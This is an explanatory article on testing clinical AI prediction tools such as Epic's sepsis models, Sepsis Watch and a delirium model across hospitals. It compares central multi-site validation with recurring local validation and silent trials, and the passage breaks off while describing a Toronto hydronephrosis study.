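# Testing AI tools in each institution's own workflow before deployment

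## How a clinical AI tool reaches the patient, and what can be tested

Clinical prediction tools are programs that use data from a patient's electronic health record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a condition or develop it soon. Hospitals use them to decide which patients to attend to first, such as those likely to need intensive care soon or to return within a month of going home. Some hospitals build their own tools, but many take a ready-made one from the company that supplies their records system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement. Epic Systems, an American company with 41.3% of the inpatient records market in 2025, trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to its customers, either as they are or adjusted to a customer's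 own data. Most hospitals that use a ready-made tool therefore did not help develop it, and people disagree about how much they should check before switching it on.

Sepsis alerts are a good example. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals want early warning because delayed treatment increases the risk of death. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality and puts sepsis hospitalisations among American adults at 1.7 million a year.

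Patel and colleagues pooled the studies of Epic's first sepsis alert and found that it did much worse in outside hospitals than in the company's own tests. Following a single alert from the bedside to the treatment helps show how the same software can do well in one place and badly in another.

### From data entry to a change in care

A clinical AI tool reaches the patient in seven steps. Staff enter data, an interface maps the data to the model's inputs, the model computes a score, the score crosses a threshold, the system sends a message, someone evaluates the message, and care changes or stays the same.

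Hospitals can differ in how quickly staff enter data, and no program can use a blood pressure that a nurse has taken but not yet typed in. At Children's National Hospital in Washington, nurses used to add up an early-warning score in their heads and enter it later. Dean, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, measured a typical delay of 54 minutes between when the vital signs were taken and when the score appeared in the record. The hospital then changed the form so that the computer added up the score. The delay fell to 20 minutes, and the share of accurate scores rose from 71% to 100%.

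How often staff take measurements also affects how current an alert is. On the wards of the five Saudi hospitals in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, staff log vital signs every four hours and level of consciousness every twelve, so an alert can rest on an observation that is half a day old. Waiting for laboratory results adds further delay. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores from its second sepsis model when the patient has no blood count yet. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the share of sepsis cases in this situation ranged from 9.8% to 30.1% across four American health systems.

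Next, an interface has to turn the entries into model inputs, for example by identifying which field holds the heart rate and which drug names count as antibiotics. Developers mostly do this on an archive, where staff have had days to add or correct entries, while a live tool gets only what has arrived by that minute. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Mind the Performance Gap*. For a year at the University of Michigan, they ran a live model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients can pick up in hospital, without showing clinical staff the scores. They then pulled the same patients' data from the research archive and scored everyone again. Of 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two feeds on at least one patient-day, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Staff may backdate vital signs, for instance, so the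 archive holds a reading that the live feed lacked at the time. The live pipeline did not run on 10 of 356 days.

Computing the score is the only step where identical software guarantees the same output from the same inputs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's second sepsis model, which combines 66 inputs in a large set of decision trees and produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. But the same input can mean different things in different workflows. The inputs include nursing assessments, medication administration and procedures, which are operational inputs because they reflect what staff did as well as the patient's condition. The fact that nurses carried out an assessment is quite informative if they do it only when they are worried about a patient, but not if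 they do it for everyone.

A score has no effect until it passes the alert threshold, the value above which the tool notifies someone, and health systems choose that value themselves. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation. Wong and colleagues worked out what each of their four health systems would need in order to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and the answers ran from 14 to 37. (Each had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 20 need not mean quite the same thing in all four.)

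Hospitals differ in how they deliver alerts to staff, regardless of the model. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the emergency department's system sent a page and an email to the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Intensive care clinicians at the Mayo Clinic don't get a page. They see a yellow icon on a monitoring screen, which turns green once they complete the treatment steps, according to *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*. The route probably matters. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports faster diagnosis after one hospital sent its alerts to the telephone service, and faster still once they went to nurses' mobile phones, although the hospital was improving its sepsis care in other ways over the same period.

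Whoever gets the alert has to decide whether to believe it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a system in which the nurse informs a physician, who reviews the child's record and marks on a form whether the criteria for sepsis are met. This takes time from a physician who has other patients, and how carefully they do it will depend on how busy the shift is and how many of last week's alerts were false. The alert's value also depends on whether the physician already suspected sepsis. Lu, Chang and colleagues interviewed developers and clinicians in Boston for *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (2021), and argue that a sepsis tool should find the cases clinicians missed, early enough for treatment to help. By that standard, a correct alert is worth less in a hospital whose staff are quick to spot sepsis without it.

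The last step is whether care changes. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antimicrobial drugs ideally within an hour of recognition when sepsis is probable or definite. They also suggest a "sepsis huddle", in which a team gathers at the bedside after a positive screen, though the evidence for this is of low certainty. A hospital with one doctor covering several wards at night may not manage that, even if another hospital with the same software can.

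### Three kinds of difference between hospitals

Most of this variation comes down to case mix, to recording and ordering, or to staff response.

Case mix means the kinds of patients an institution sees and how sick they are. It can vary a lot even among hospitals that treat the same complaint. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of the tumours at specialist cancer centres were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centres.

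Recording and ordering covers when staff measure things, which tests and drugs they order, and how the results reach the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays. Given one image with a fracture and one without, it scored the fractured hip higher 78% of the time. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the figure fell to 67%. When they also matched the images on scanner make and the urgency of the order, it fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from the way the hospitals handled patients whom doctors already suspected of having a fracture, and another hospital may handle them differently. Van Calster and colleagues also point out that a model can do worse where staff measure its inputs more strictly than at the hospitals that supplied its data.

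Staff response covers who gets the tool's message, whether they trust it, and whether anyone is free to act on it. Recording, ordering tests and staff response make up a hospital's workflow, meaning the sequence in which staff record, test, decide and act, and who does each step.

### How to measure an alert

The hip-fracture percentages are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common measure in this field. An AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but nearly useless for predicting a nurse's workload.

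That requires measures taken at a particular threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Its inverse is the number needed to evaluate, which is how many alerts staff must look into to find one true case.

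PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. For example, a hypothetical alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% might be used on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A, 2% prevalence | Hospital B, 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 80 |
| True alerts (60% of them) | 12 | 48 |
| Patients without sepsis | 980 | 920 |
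| False alerts (10% of them) | 98 | 92 |
| All alerts | 110 | 140 |
| PPV | 11% | 34% |
| Number needed to evaluate | about 9 | about 3 |

The tool is the same in both columns, but staff at Hospital A follow up on three times as many alerts for each real case. The figures are invented but close to real ones. When Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston, they found a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a prevalence of 3.3%, which gave a PPV of 14.5%.

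Studies for regulatory approval can hide the problem, because often about half of their patients have the disease. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, use the example of an approved tool that finds blood clots in the lungs with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 50% prevalence, its PPV is 95%, so 5% of its flags are false alarms. At a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of its flags are false alarms.

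The Boston data suggest that a hospital can't work out a tool's PPV by combining its own prevalence with the published sensitivity and specificity, because sensitivity and specificity also vary with case mix. Among patients under 34, 0.7% of stays involved sepsis, specificity was 99.2% and the PPV was 22.9%. Among patients over 69, prevalence was ten times as high, at 7.0%, but specificity dropped to 67.8% and the PPV was only 13.7%.

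Results also depend on whether predictions are scored per hospital stay or per hour. The Boston figures so far count each stay as one case, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or one correct alert in 25. The per-stay method makes the tool look better because, for patients who develop sepsis, it uses only the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alarms. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms were silencing later, correct alerts.

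Even the count of true cases is uncertain, because sepsis has no gold-standard definition (*Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*). Researchers usually identify cases from patient records. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so their data could not show an untreated case as one that the alert or the staff had missed.

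The remaining measure, calibration, is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the rates that occur. A model can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its AUROC showed no steady decline between 2001 and 2011, but by the end of that period its average predicted risk was 7.6% while 2.8% of patients died. Calibration matters most where doctors act on the predicted risk, for instance by offering a biopsy to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%.

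### Four kinds of validation

Validation means checking a model's predictions against what happened to patients. Internal validation uses the same patient population that the developer built the model on, typically by holding back part of the data. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same place. External validation tests the finished model on data from other places. Van Calster and colleagues count temporal validation as a type of external validation, but a model can pass one and fail the other. Local validation tests the model on the data and in the workflow of the institution that is about to use it. How many of the seven steps local validation covers depends on how the hospital carries it out.

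| Kind of validation | Steps it tests |
|---|---|
| Internal | Score and threshold, on the developer's data |
| Temporal | Score and threshold, including the effect of changes in patients and data entry over time |
| External | Score and threshold, with other hospitals' patients and data entry |
| Local, on archived records | Score and threshold, with the hospital's own patients and data entry |
| Local, live but hidden from staff ("silent mode") | The same, plus the mapping of live data |
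| Local, live with staff responding | All seven, from data entry to the change in care |

Internal, temporal and external validation usually run on archived data, which can miss problems in the live data feed, as happened with the Michigan infection model. Ötles and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.778 on archived data from the year before launch and 0.767 live. When they later scored the launch year from the archive, they got 0.783. Changes in patients and practice therefore had not worsened the model's ranking of patients, and the loss came from the live data feed. The loss was small and not statistically significant. But in the first half of the year, replacing just the live medication histories with the archived ones raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. This pointed to a specific fault that engineers could look for and that archive tests at other hospitals would not have revealed.

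Live testing at every site takes time and expertise, though, and a hospital with few sepsis cases may learn little from its own data. The three main views on where to test differ on how much a hospital must still find out for itself before the alerts go live if the tool has already done well at many others. Those who favour one large test across many hospitals think the answer is very little. Others hold that case mix and recording differ so much, and change so often, that every hospital has to test the tool on its own data and keep doing so. The third view is that even local data testing is too narrow, since a hospital can confirm that the scores are accurate and still not know whether its staff will use them well.

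## The case for testing once across many hospitals

Supporters of central testing want hospitals to be able to rely on evidence from elsewhere, much as they do when they buy a drug. A single hospital often lacks enough patients for a good test, as well as staff who can extract and analyse the data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study should include at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition. A hospital that sees one sepsis case a week would need two to four years to reach that. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, Michael Blum calls such evaluations "very hard for a care delivery organization to do", if not impossible. Blum's company, BeeKeeperAI, sells this kind of testing, but few small hospitals would disagree with him.

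Outside testers also have less reason to want a good result than the developer or a hospital that has already paid for the tool. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) recommends independent research teams because they give a better idea of whether results replicate.

Testing across a varied group of hospitals should also expose a model that depends on one hospital's habits, like the hip-fracture model that picked up on scanner make and the urgency of the order, because it should do badly at some of them. Van Calster and colleagues, who are sceptical of validation claims in general, concede that if a model did well in tens of locations, with recent data and little difference between sites, this would be "an important and reassuring finding".

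Testing once could also save time and money. Hundreds of American hospitals use Epic's second sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues, and if each tested it separately, they would repeat much of the same analysis while patients waited. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Brian Anderson recalls talking to one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which he says was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies. Much of that spending comes after a tool goes live, though, so a central test before purchase would not remove it.

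### The forms a central test takes

The most common form of this testing is the external validation study. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) want journals to make external validation a benchmark for publishing medical AI. Van Calster and colleagues doubt that such a rule helps, because a developer who needs one outside result can pick a setting where the model does well and report only that result.

Regulators apply a similar idea to medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices after the maker shows that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Any hospital in the country may then buy it. The supporting study often includes a much higher proportion of patients with the disease than a hospital would normally see, which inflates the PPV, as in the blood-clot example from Klontzas and colleagues. Clearance is therefore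 reasonable evidence that a device can find its target disease, but poor evidence of how many false alarms a particular department will get.

A randomised trial goes further by assigning patients, wards or whole hospitals by chance to care with or without the tool and comparing how the patients fare. It covers every step from data entry to the change in care, and a large trial can do this at many hospitals at once. But the result depends on the staff who took part, so a hospital with fewer nurses may not get the same benefit. Trials are also slow and expensive, and *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers rarely study the clinical impact of deployed models. In practice, external validation is often the last test before a tool goes live.

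### What became of the assurance laboratories

The most ambitious proposal was a permanent network of testing laboratories, supported jointly by government and industry. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* because the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and keep assessing it in use. The laboratories would test models against agreed best practices and share the reports widely. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Shah and colleagues also considered laboratories run by individual hospitals, government or companies, and suggested starting with a few that would try different approaches.

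CHAI, whose leaders had helped write the proposal, took it up. Its *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024), a draft for public comment, argued that developers faced too many competing standards and that hospitals had no clear basis for choosing what to buy. More than 200 sets of AI guidelines already existed worldwide, and most were too abstract to use in everyday work. A network of laboratories could have given a small hospital the same test report as a large one. *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, an article from Mayo Clinic Platform, the technology arm of one of CHAI's founding members, made this point in arguing against leaving each provider to set up its own laboratory. It also warned that a national network would probably fall short if it ignored local workflows.

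Anderson hoped for about 30 laboratories, covering the country's regions and populations. The Biden administration supported the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff and resources to do the work itself. But when about 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get access to the results.

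The first certified service opened in 2025. It used BeeKeeperAI's software to let developers test heart-failure models on data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. At launch, no models were being tested or waiting to be tested. Blum told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups weren't ready, while others were already selling and feared that another validation "could create waves for them". The service could not test a tool on a buyer's own data. CHAI also let each vendor decide whether to publish its results, so hospitals might have seen mainly favorable ones.

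By then CHAI had changed course. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratory plan collapsed around the start of 2025, and he now calls it a misstep. CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but they wanted monitoring after deployment. The plan also lost political support. In October 2025 two senior health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. In early 2026 the American Heart Association was working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller laboratory for predictive tools in heart disease.

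The network's experience shows that somebody has to pay for independent testing and that developers already selling a product have little reason to volunteer for it. The network tested too few models to show whether central tests are accurate.

### Two tools that worked elsewhere

Some tools work well outside the hospital where they were developed. Sepsis Watch is a neural network that researchers at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina trained on patient records from 2014 and 2015. Duke has used it since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The visits came from four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two stand-alone.

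The researchers ran the model on archived data for each hour of a patient's first 36 hours. An alert counted as correct if the patient met the criteria for sepsis within the next 12 hours, and each alert suppressed further ones for eight hours. They excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving, which removed some of the easiest cases. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. It had been 0.943 on later patients at Duke, so performance fell little, if at all, when the model was tested elsewhere.

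The study's 2024 preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, includes results at different alert thresholds for each department.

| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity, threshold 0.6 | PPV, threshold 0.6 | Sensitivity if PPV is held at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% | 20% | 76% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% | 19% | 71% |
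| Wadsworth (stand-alone) | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Green (stand-alone) | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% | 13% | 27% |

Green had the best AUROC, but its PPV was the worst because so few of its patients had sepsis. If managers there had required one alert in five to be correct, as at Akron City, the tool would have missed almost three-quarters of the cases. They might reasonably have accepted more false alarms, since a threshold of 0.6 would have produced only about three alerts a day at Green, compared with 29 at Akron City. A central test can supply these figures, but it can't show which trade-off a department should make. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which local clinicians check whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

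The result is good evidence for transfer, with some limits. All four departments belong to one health system, and Valan and colleagues say that performance beyond North Carolina and Ohio remains unknown. Most of the researchers work at Duke, so the study lacks the independence that supporters of central testing value. They also used Duke's definition of sepsis, which requires a blood culture order, and the model may do less well against another definition. A test on archived records can't show that patients would have fared better with the model in use. The researchers note that some studies of sepsis alerts have found fewer deaths, while others have found that a system could predict sepsis without changing care.

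The second example is a model that ran live. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed it to estimate the risk of delirium, partly from the text of clinical notes. Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that is common among older people in hospital, and staff often miss it. The model's developers reported in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (2025) that detection rose fourfold at the hospital after the model went live. They then ran it at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which cover 33,095 admissions of patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care. The AUROC was 0.91 at Morningside and 0.94 at the original hospital.

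At Morningside, the average monthly share of patients found to have delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the launch. Age does not explain the rise, because patients before the launch were slightly older, which should have made delirium more common then. But only 25.9% of flagged patients had delirium, so staff assessed about three patients without it for each one who had it. That percentage was even lower at the original hospital, at 19.4%, so the move did not cause the false alarms. The study did not find shorter stays or fewer complications.

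The accuracy figures may be too high, because staff used the model to decide whom to screen repeatedly. If they looked less closely at unflagged patients, they will have missed some delirium among them, and those patients will have been counted as correctly unflagged. Morningside was also a fairly easy test, because the two hospitals belong to the same health system and probably share many of their recording habits, although Morningside's patients were older and differed in race and in their reasons for admission.

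Other models' performance has dropped more on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (2026), a review, describes a delirium model for older intensive-care patients. Its AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset. Another delirium tool did well at a new hospital only after retraining on local data, and the review questions whether health systems can keep retraining tools this way. In *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), three models that predict death among sepsis patients with liver injury each lost between 0.066 and 0.106 in AUROC at an independent Chinese hospital. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, calls results like those of Sepsis Watch uncommon.

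### From the tested hospitals to the next one

A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool wants to know how it will do there, and the average across test sites does not answer that. Statisticians use a prediction interval, the range in which the result at one new site will probably fall. In its simplest form it is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ measures how much true performance varies between sites and SE is the uncertainty in the average. The multiplier t depends on the number of sites, and for a 95% interval it is about 3.2 with four sites and 2.1 with 24. Adding sites makes both t and SE smaller, but it does nothing to τ. If hospitals really do differ, no amount of central testing will make the interval narrow.

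Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The predicted risks were much less reliable. On average there were 0.65 deaths for each one the model predicted, but the interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could therefore see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many. The 24 tests gave a fair idea of how well the model would rank patients at the next hospital, but almost no idea of whether its predicted risks would be right.

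The same calculation gives a better result for Sepsis Watch. Treating the four Ohio AUROCs as a random sample gives an interval from about 0.85 to the maximum of 1, and even the lower end would be good. But the interval applies only to a fifth department from the same pool as the other four, which doesn't include a hospital in rural Texas or Mumbai.

Youssef and colleagues, who criticize central testing, object that researchers tend to choose test data because it is convenient and available, and that there is no validated measure of how similar two patient populations are. Without such a measure, a buyer can't tell whether the tested hospitals are similar enough to its own.

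Ning and colleagues show that similar outcome rates can be a misleading guide to whether a prediction model will work in a new population. The RACA score, which researchers developed from a German registry in 2011, predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. This happened in 43.8% of the German cases. Two European studies with rates of 44% and 50% found that the score's predictions were off for some groups of patients, while a study with a rate of 28% found good calibration. In an Asian population with a rate of 8.2%, researchers had to adjust the score's baseline, and a score developed on local data later beat it. Ning and colleagues conclude that a good result in a different population can be due to chance, and that a bad one may reflect the data more than the model.

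Defenders of central testing can answer much of this with better tests. Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing models on data from several sites, leaving out each site in turn and testing on it a model trained on the others. This shows how much performance varies at places the model has not seen. They also suggest including the type of hospital as an input. Ning and colleagues want developers to define the population a model is for, and to study differences between centres while building it. A buyer has far better grounds for confidence in a tool with a narrow stated use, tested on a representative sample of the hospitals that fit that use, than in one tested wherever data was available.

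Stated limits on the conditions a tool was tested under are more useful for comparing patients than for comparing workflow. A hospital can easily check whether its patients' ages and its sepsis rate fall within the tested range. It would have more trouble checking whether its nurses chart as promptly as those at the test sites, or whether its live data feed delivers the same inputs, and test reports seldom describe these things in enough detail to compare.

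Researchers who favour large multi-site studies still recommend a local step. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and then advised hospitals to validate it themselves. Van Calster and colleagues want many more multi-site studies, but they also recommend a local study before a model goes into use anywhere. A good multi-site result can shorten the local study, because a hospital that already knows a tool ranks patients well across varied sites can concentrate on the data feed, the threshold and the number of alerts its staff can handle.

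## The case for testing at every hospital, again and again

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a 2023 letter to *Nature Medicine*, Youssef and colleagues ask each hospital to test a model on its own data before using it, and to repeat the test for as long as the model runs. They call this recurring local validation. The practice is new to hospitals but ordinary in commercial software, where engineers monitor every running copy of a model and update it when its performance slips.

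### From varying data to repeated tests

Patient data differ between places and change over time. Youssef and colleagues cite a test of one mortality model at 179 American hospitals, where such differences turned up everywhere and significantly affected performance. An external validation therefore supports a claim about one population at one facility during one period. Companies sell their models far more widely than that and can't find representative test data for every future customer.

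Some fields have hardly any outside evidence. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. Only nine reported a test at another institution. The reviewers expect such models to reach patients sooner through local development and adaptation than through a wide rollout.

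Operational inputs make the problem worse because they reflect how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, given how much the patients, care protocols and data collection differ. They think such a model perhaps *should not* work everywhere.

Even if a model stayed accurate at every hospital, it might be useful at only some of them. A readmission score helps only if the hospital acts on it, for example by arranging a home visit, and hospitals will act in different ways. An AUROC from elsewhere can't measure how much a hospital's response helps its own patients, or whether the benefits are shared fairly among them.

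Youssef and colleagues would require a pilot phase even at a hospital that closely resembles one where the tool has done well, because two hospitals with a similar patient mix may have "vastly different care workflows, processes, and equipment".

The premises are well supported, but they establish only that performance can vary, not that it will vary enough to matter in each case. Sepsis Watch lost little or nothing when it moved from North Carolina to Ohio. The letter calls external validation insufficient, while the preprint suggests it may not even be necessary. The letter's weaker claim is easier to defend, because a hospital choosing among five products can't realistically run all five on its own wards, and outside results are the obvious way to narrow the list.

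### How a hospital's habits get into a model

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) provides the best evidence on operational inputs. It uses the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals to compare two kinds of information about a laboratory test: its result and when a doctor ordered it.

For each type of test, the researchers picked one of a patient's results at random and built simple models to predict whether the patient would be alive three years later. Every model included age, sex and race. One version added the result. Another instead added the hour and weekday of the order and, if the patient had had the same test before, the time since the last one. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and for 118 of these (68%) the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

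For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived three years, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night; the test itself doesn't harm anyone. The time between tests also reflected how sick patients were. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test did worse than patients with an abnormal count who hadn't had the test for at least a year.

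Whether a doctor ordered a test was also associated with survival for 233 of 272 types of test, usually because the patients who had the test were sicker. For 22 types, including cholesterol tests, an order was associated with better survival, because doctors at these hospitals ordered these tests at routine check-ups.

A model trained on such data learns what a 4 am test means in Boston. If another hospital drew everyone's blood at 4 am to have results ready for the morning round, the model would rate its patients as sicker than they are, even though the software and the blood counts were correct. Agniel and colleagues didn't try their models anywhere else, so the size of this effect is unknown, but they warn that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. They also say it would need updating as practice changed.

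Leaving out operational inputs would make a model easier to move between hospitals, but often less accurate. For 127 of the 210 test types with repeat measurements, the best model used both the timing and the result. The timing of an order reflects the doctor's experience and impression of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the record. This kind of information is also hard to remove completely. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model based on 39 laboratory measurements. Its developers used a second model to fill in values for tests that doctors hadn't ordered, but some information about which tests the doctors had chosen still reached the predictions.

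Some inputs to an AI tool depend more than others on what staff suspect. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, distinguish measurements that staff take routinely, such as vital signs, from those they take only in particular situations, such as blood cultures. Before any testing, a buyer could ask the vendor for a list of the tool's inputs and count how many are of the second kind.

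### The procedure

Youssef and colleagues only outline how a hospital would do this. Hellmeier and colleagues describe a fuller procedure, as do Awais and Rehman (2026) in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. Hellmeier and colleagues have a commercial interest in the adoption of their method, because they work for or own shares in x-cardiac, a German company, and some have applied for a patent on parts of the method. Together the three accounts suggest the following order.

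1. Map the inputs. Staff match each model input to a field in their own records and check its units and when it becomes available. This catches inputs that the hospital doesn't record, or records differently. Lee and colleagues note that hospitals are inconsistent in recording blood loss and lung function, for example, which several surgical models need.

2. Test on past local data. Mapping shows that the inputs exist, but not that the model ranks local patients well or gets their risks right. Awais and Rehman advise breaking the results down by scanner and imaging protocol where possible. For a model that produces a new score every few minutes, Hellmeier and colleagues would also check how long before the event it gave its warning.

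3. Run in silent mode. The tool processes live data while staff see none of its output. This catches faults in the live feed, like those that Ötles and colleagues found at Michigan, which an archive hides. A hospital without a usable archive can start here.

4. Set the alert threshold. The silent run shows how many current patients each possible threshold would flag, and managers can compare that with the time their staff have. The chest X-ray team in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used a silent run in Britain's National Health Service to choose the tool's settings.

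5. Adjust or retrain, if the rules and the vendor allow it. Sometimes no threshold gives acceptable results. The hospital can then restrict the tool to certain patients, recalibrate it or have it retrained on local data. Youssef and colleagues say that small amounts of data can be enough, and cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. A retrained model needs a further test on patients it has not seen, because otherwise the hospital may be measuring how well it memorised the old ones.

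6. Launch. Staff see the output for the first time, so problems with trust, interruptions and follow-up can appear.

7. Retest, on a schedule and after changes. Everything before this describes the hospital as it was at launch.

Youssef and colleagues list the ability to assess usefulness among the main advantages of local validation, but only the last two steps provide it. *AI as an intervention* points out that a silent trial doesn't influence clinical decisions, so it can't show whether flagging patients improves their care.

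### When to test again

Hellmeier and colleagues propose three triggers for retesting. The first is a fixed schedule, with frequent tests at first and fewer once the hospital knows how quickly its data change. The second is an event, such as a safety incident or a new clinical procedure, which clinicians will usually notice before the manufacturer does. The third is automatic monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs. For radiology, Awais and Rehman add scanner upgrades, new software versions and changes in imaging protocol.

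There is little evidence on how often performance changes. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 records for *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met their criteria, and few of those monitored a tool in live use. One study found that calibration deteriorated while the model's ranking of patients stayed fairly stable, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Another traced harmful shifts to the pandemic and to changes in laboratory assays and patients' ages. A third monitored a blood-culture model in real time and found that its performance stayed stable while the clinical context was changing. These results are a reason to check regularly, but not to assume that every model decays.

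Retesting is also harder than the first test because staff now act on the tool's flags, which changes patients' outcomes. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. In silent mode, its PPV is 30%. After launch, staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the deteriorations, so the measured PPV falls to 15% even though the tool is working. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will learn to underestimate the risk to such patients and may stop flagging them.

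One study in the review by El Arab and colleagues showed that successful models can appear to worsen in this way, and that monitoring that accounts for the effect can prevent harmful retraining. Hellmeier and colleagues, whose method depends on repeated retraining, concede that the long-term consequences need more research. At a minimum, a hospital should record which patients staff treated because of an alert, or it won't be able to interpret its second test.

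### A silent trial that caught a failure

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a fault that would have made a tool useless (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). The researchers had developed a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys caused by urine not draining properly. Many cases resolve without treatment, but doctors follow these children with repeated ultrasound scans and sometimes invasive tests that involve radiation. The model used an ultrasound image to predict which kidneys would need surgery, so that other children could avoid some of those tests.

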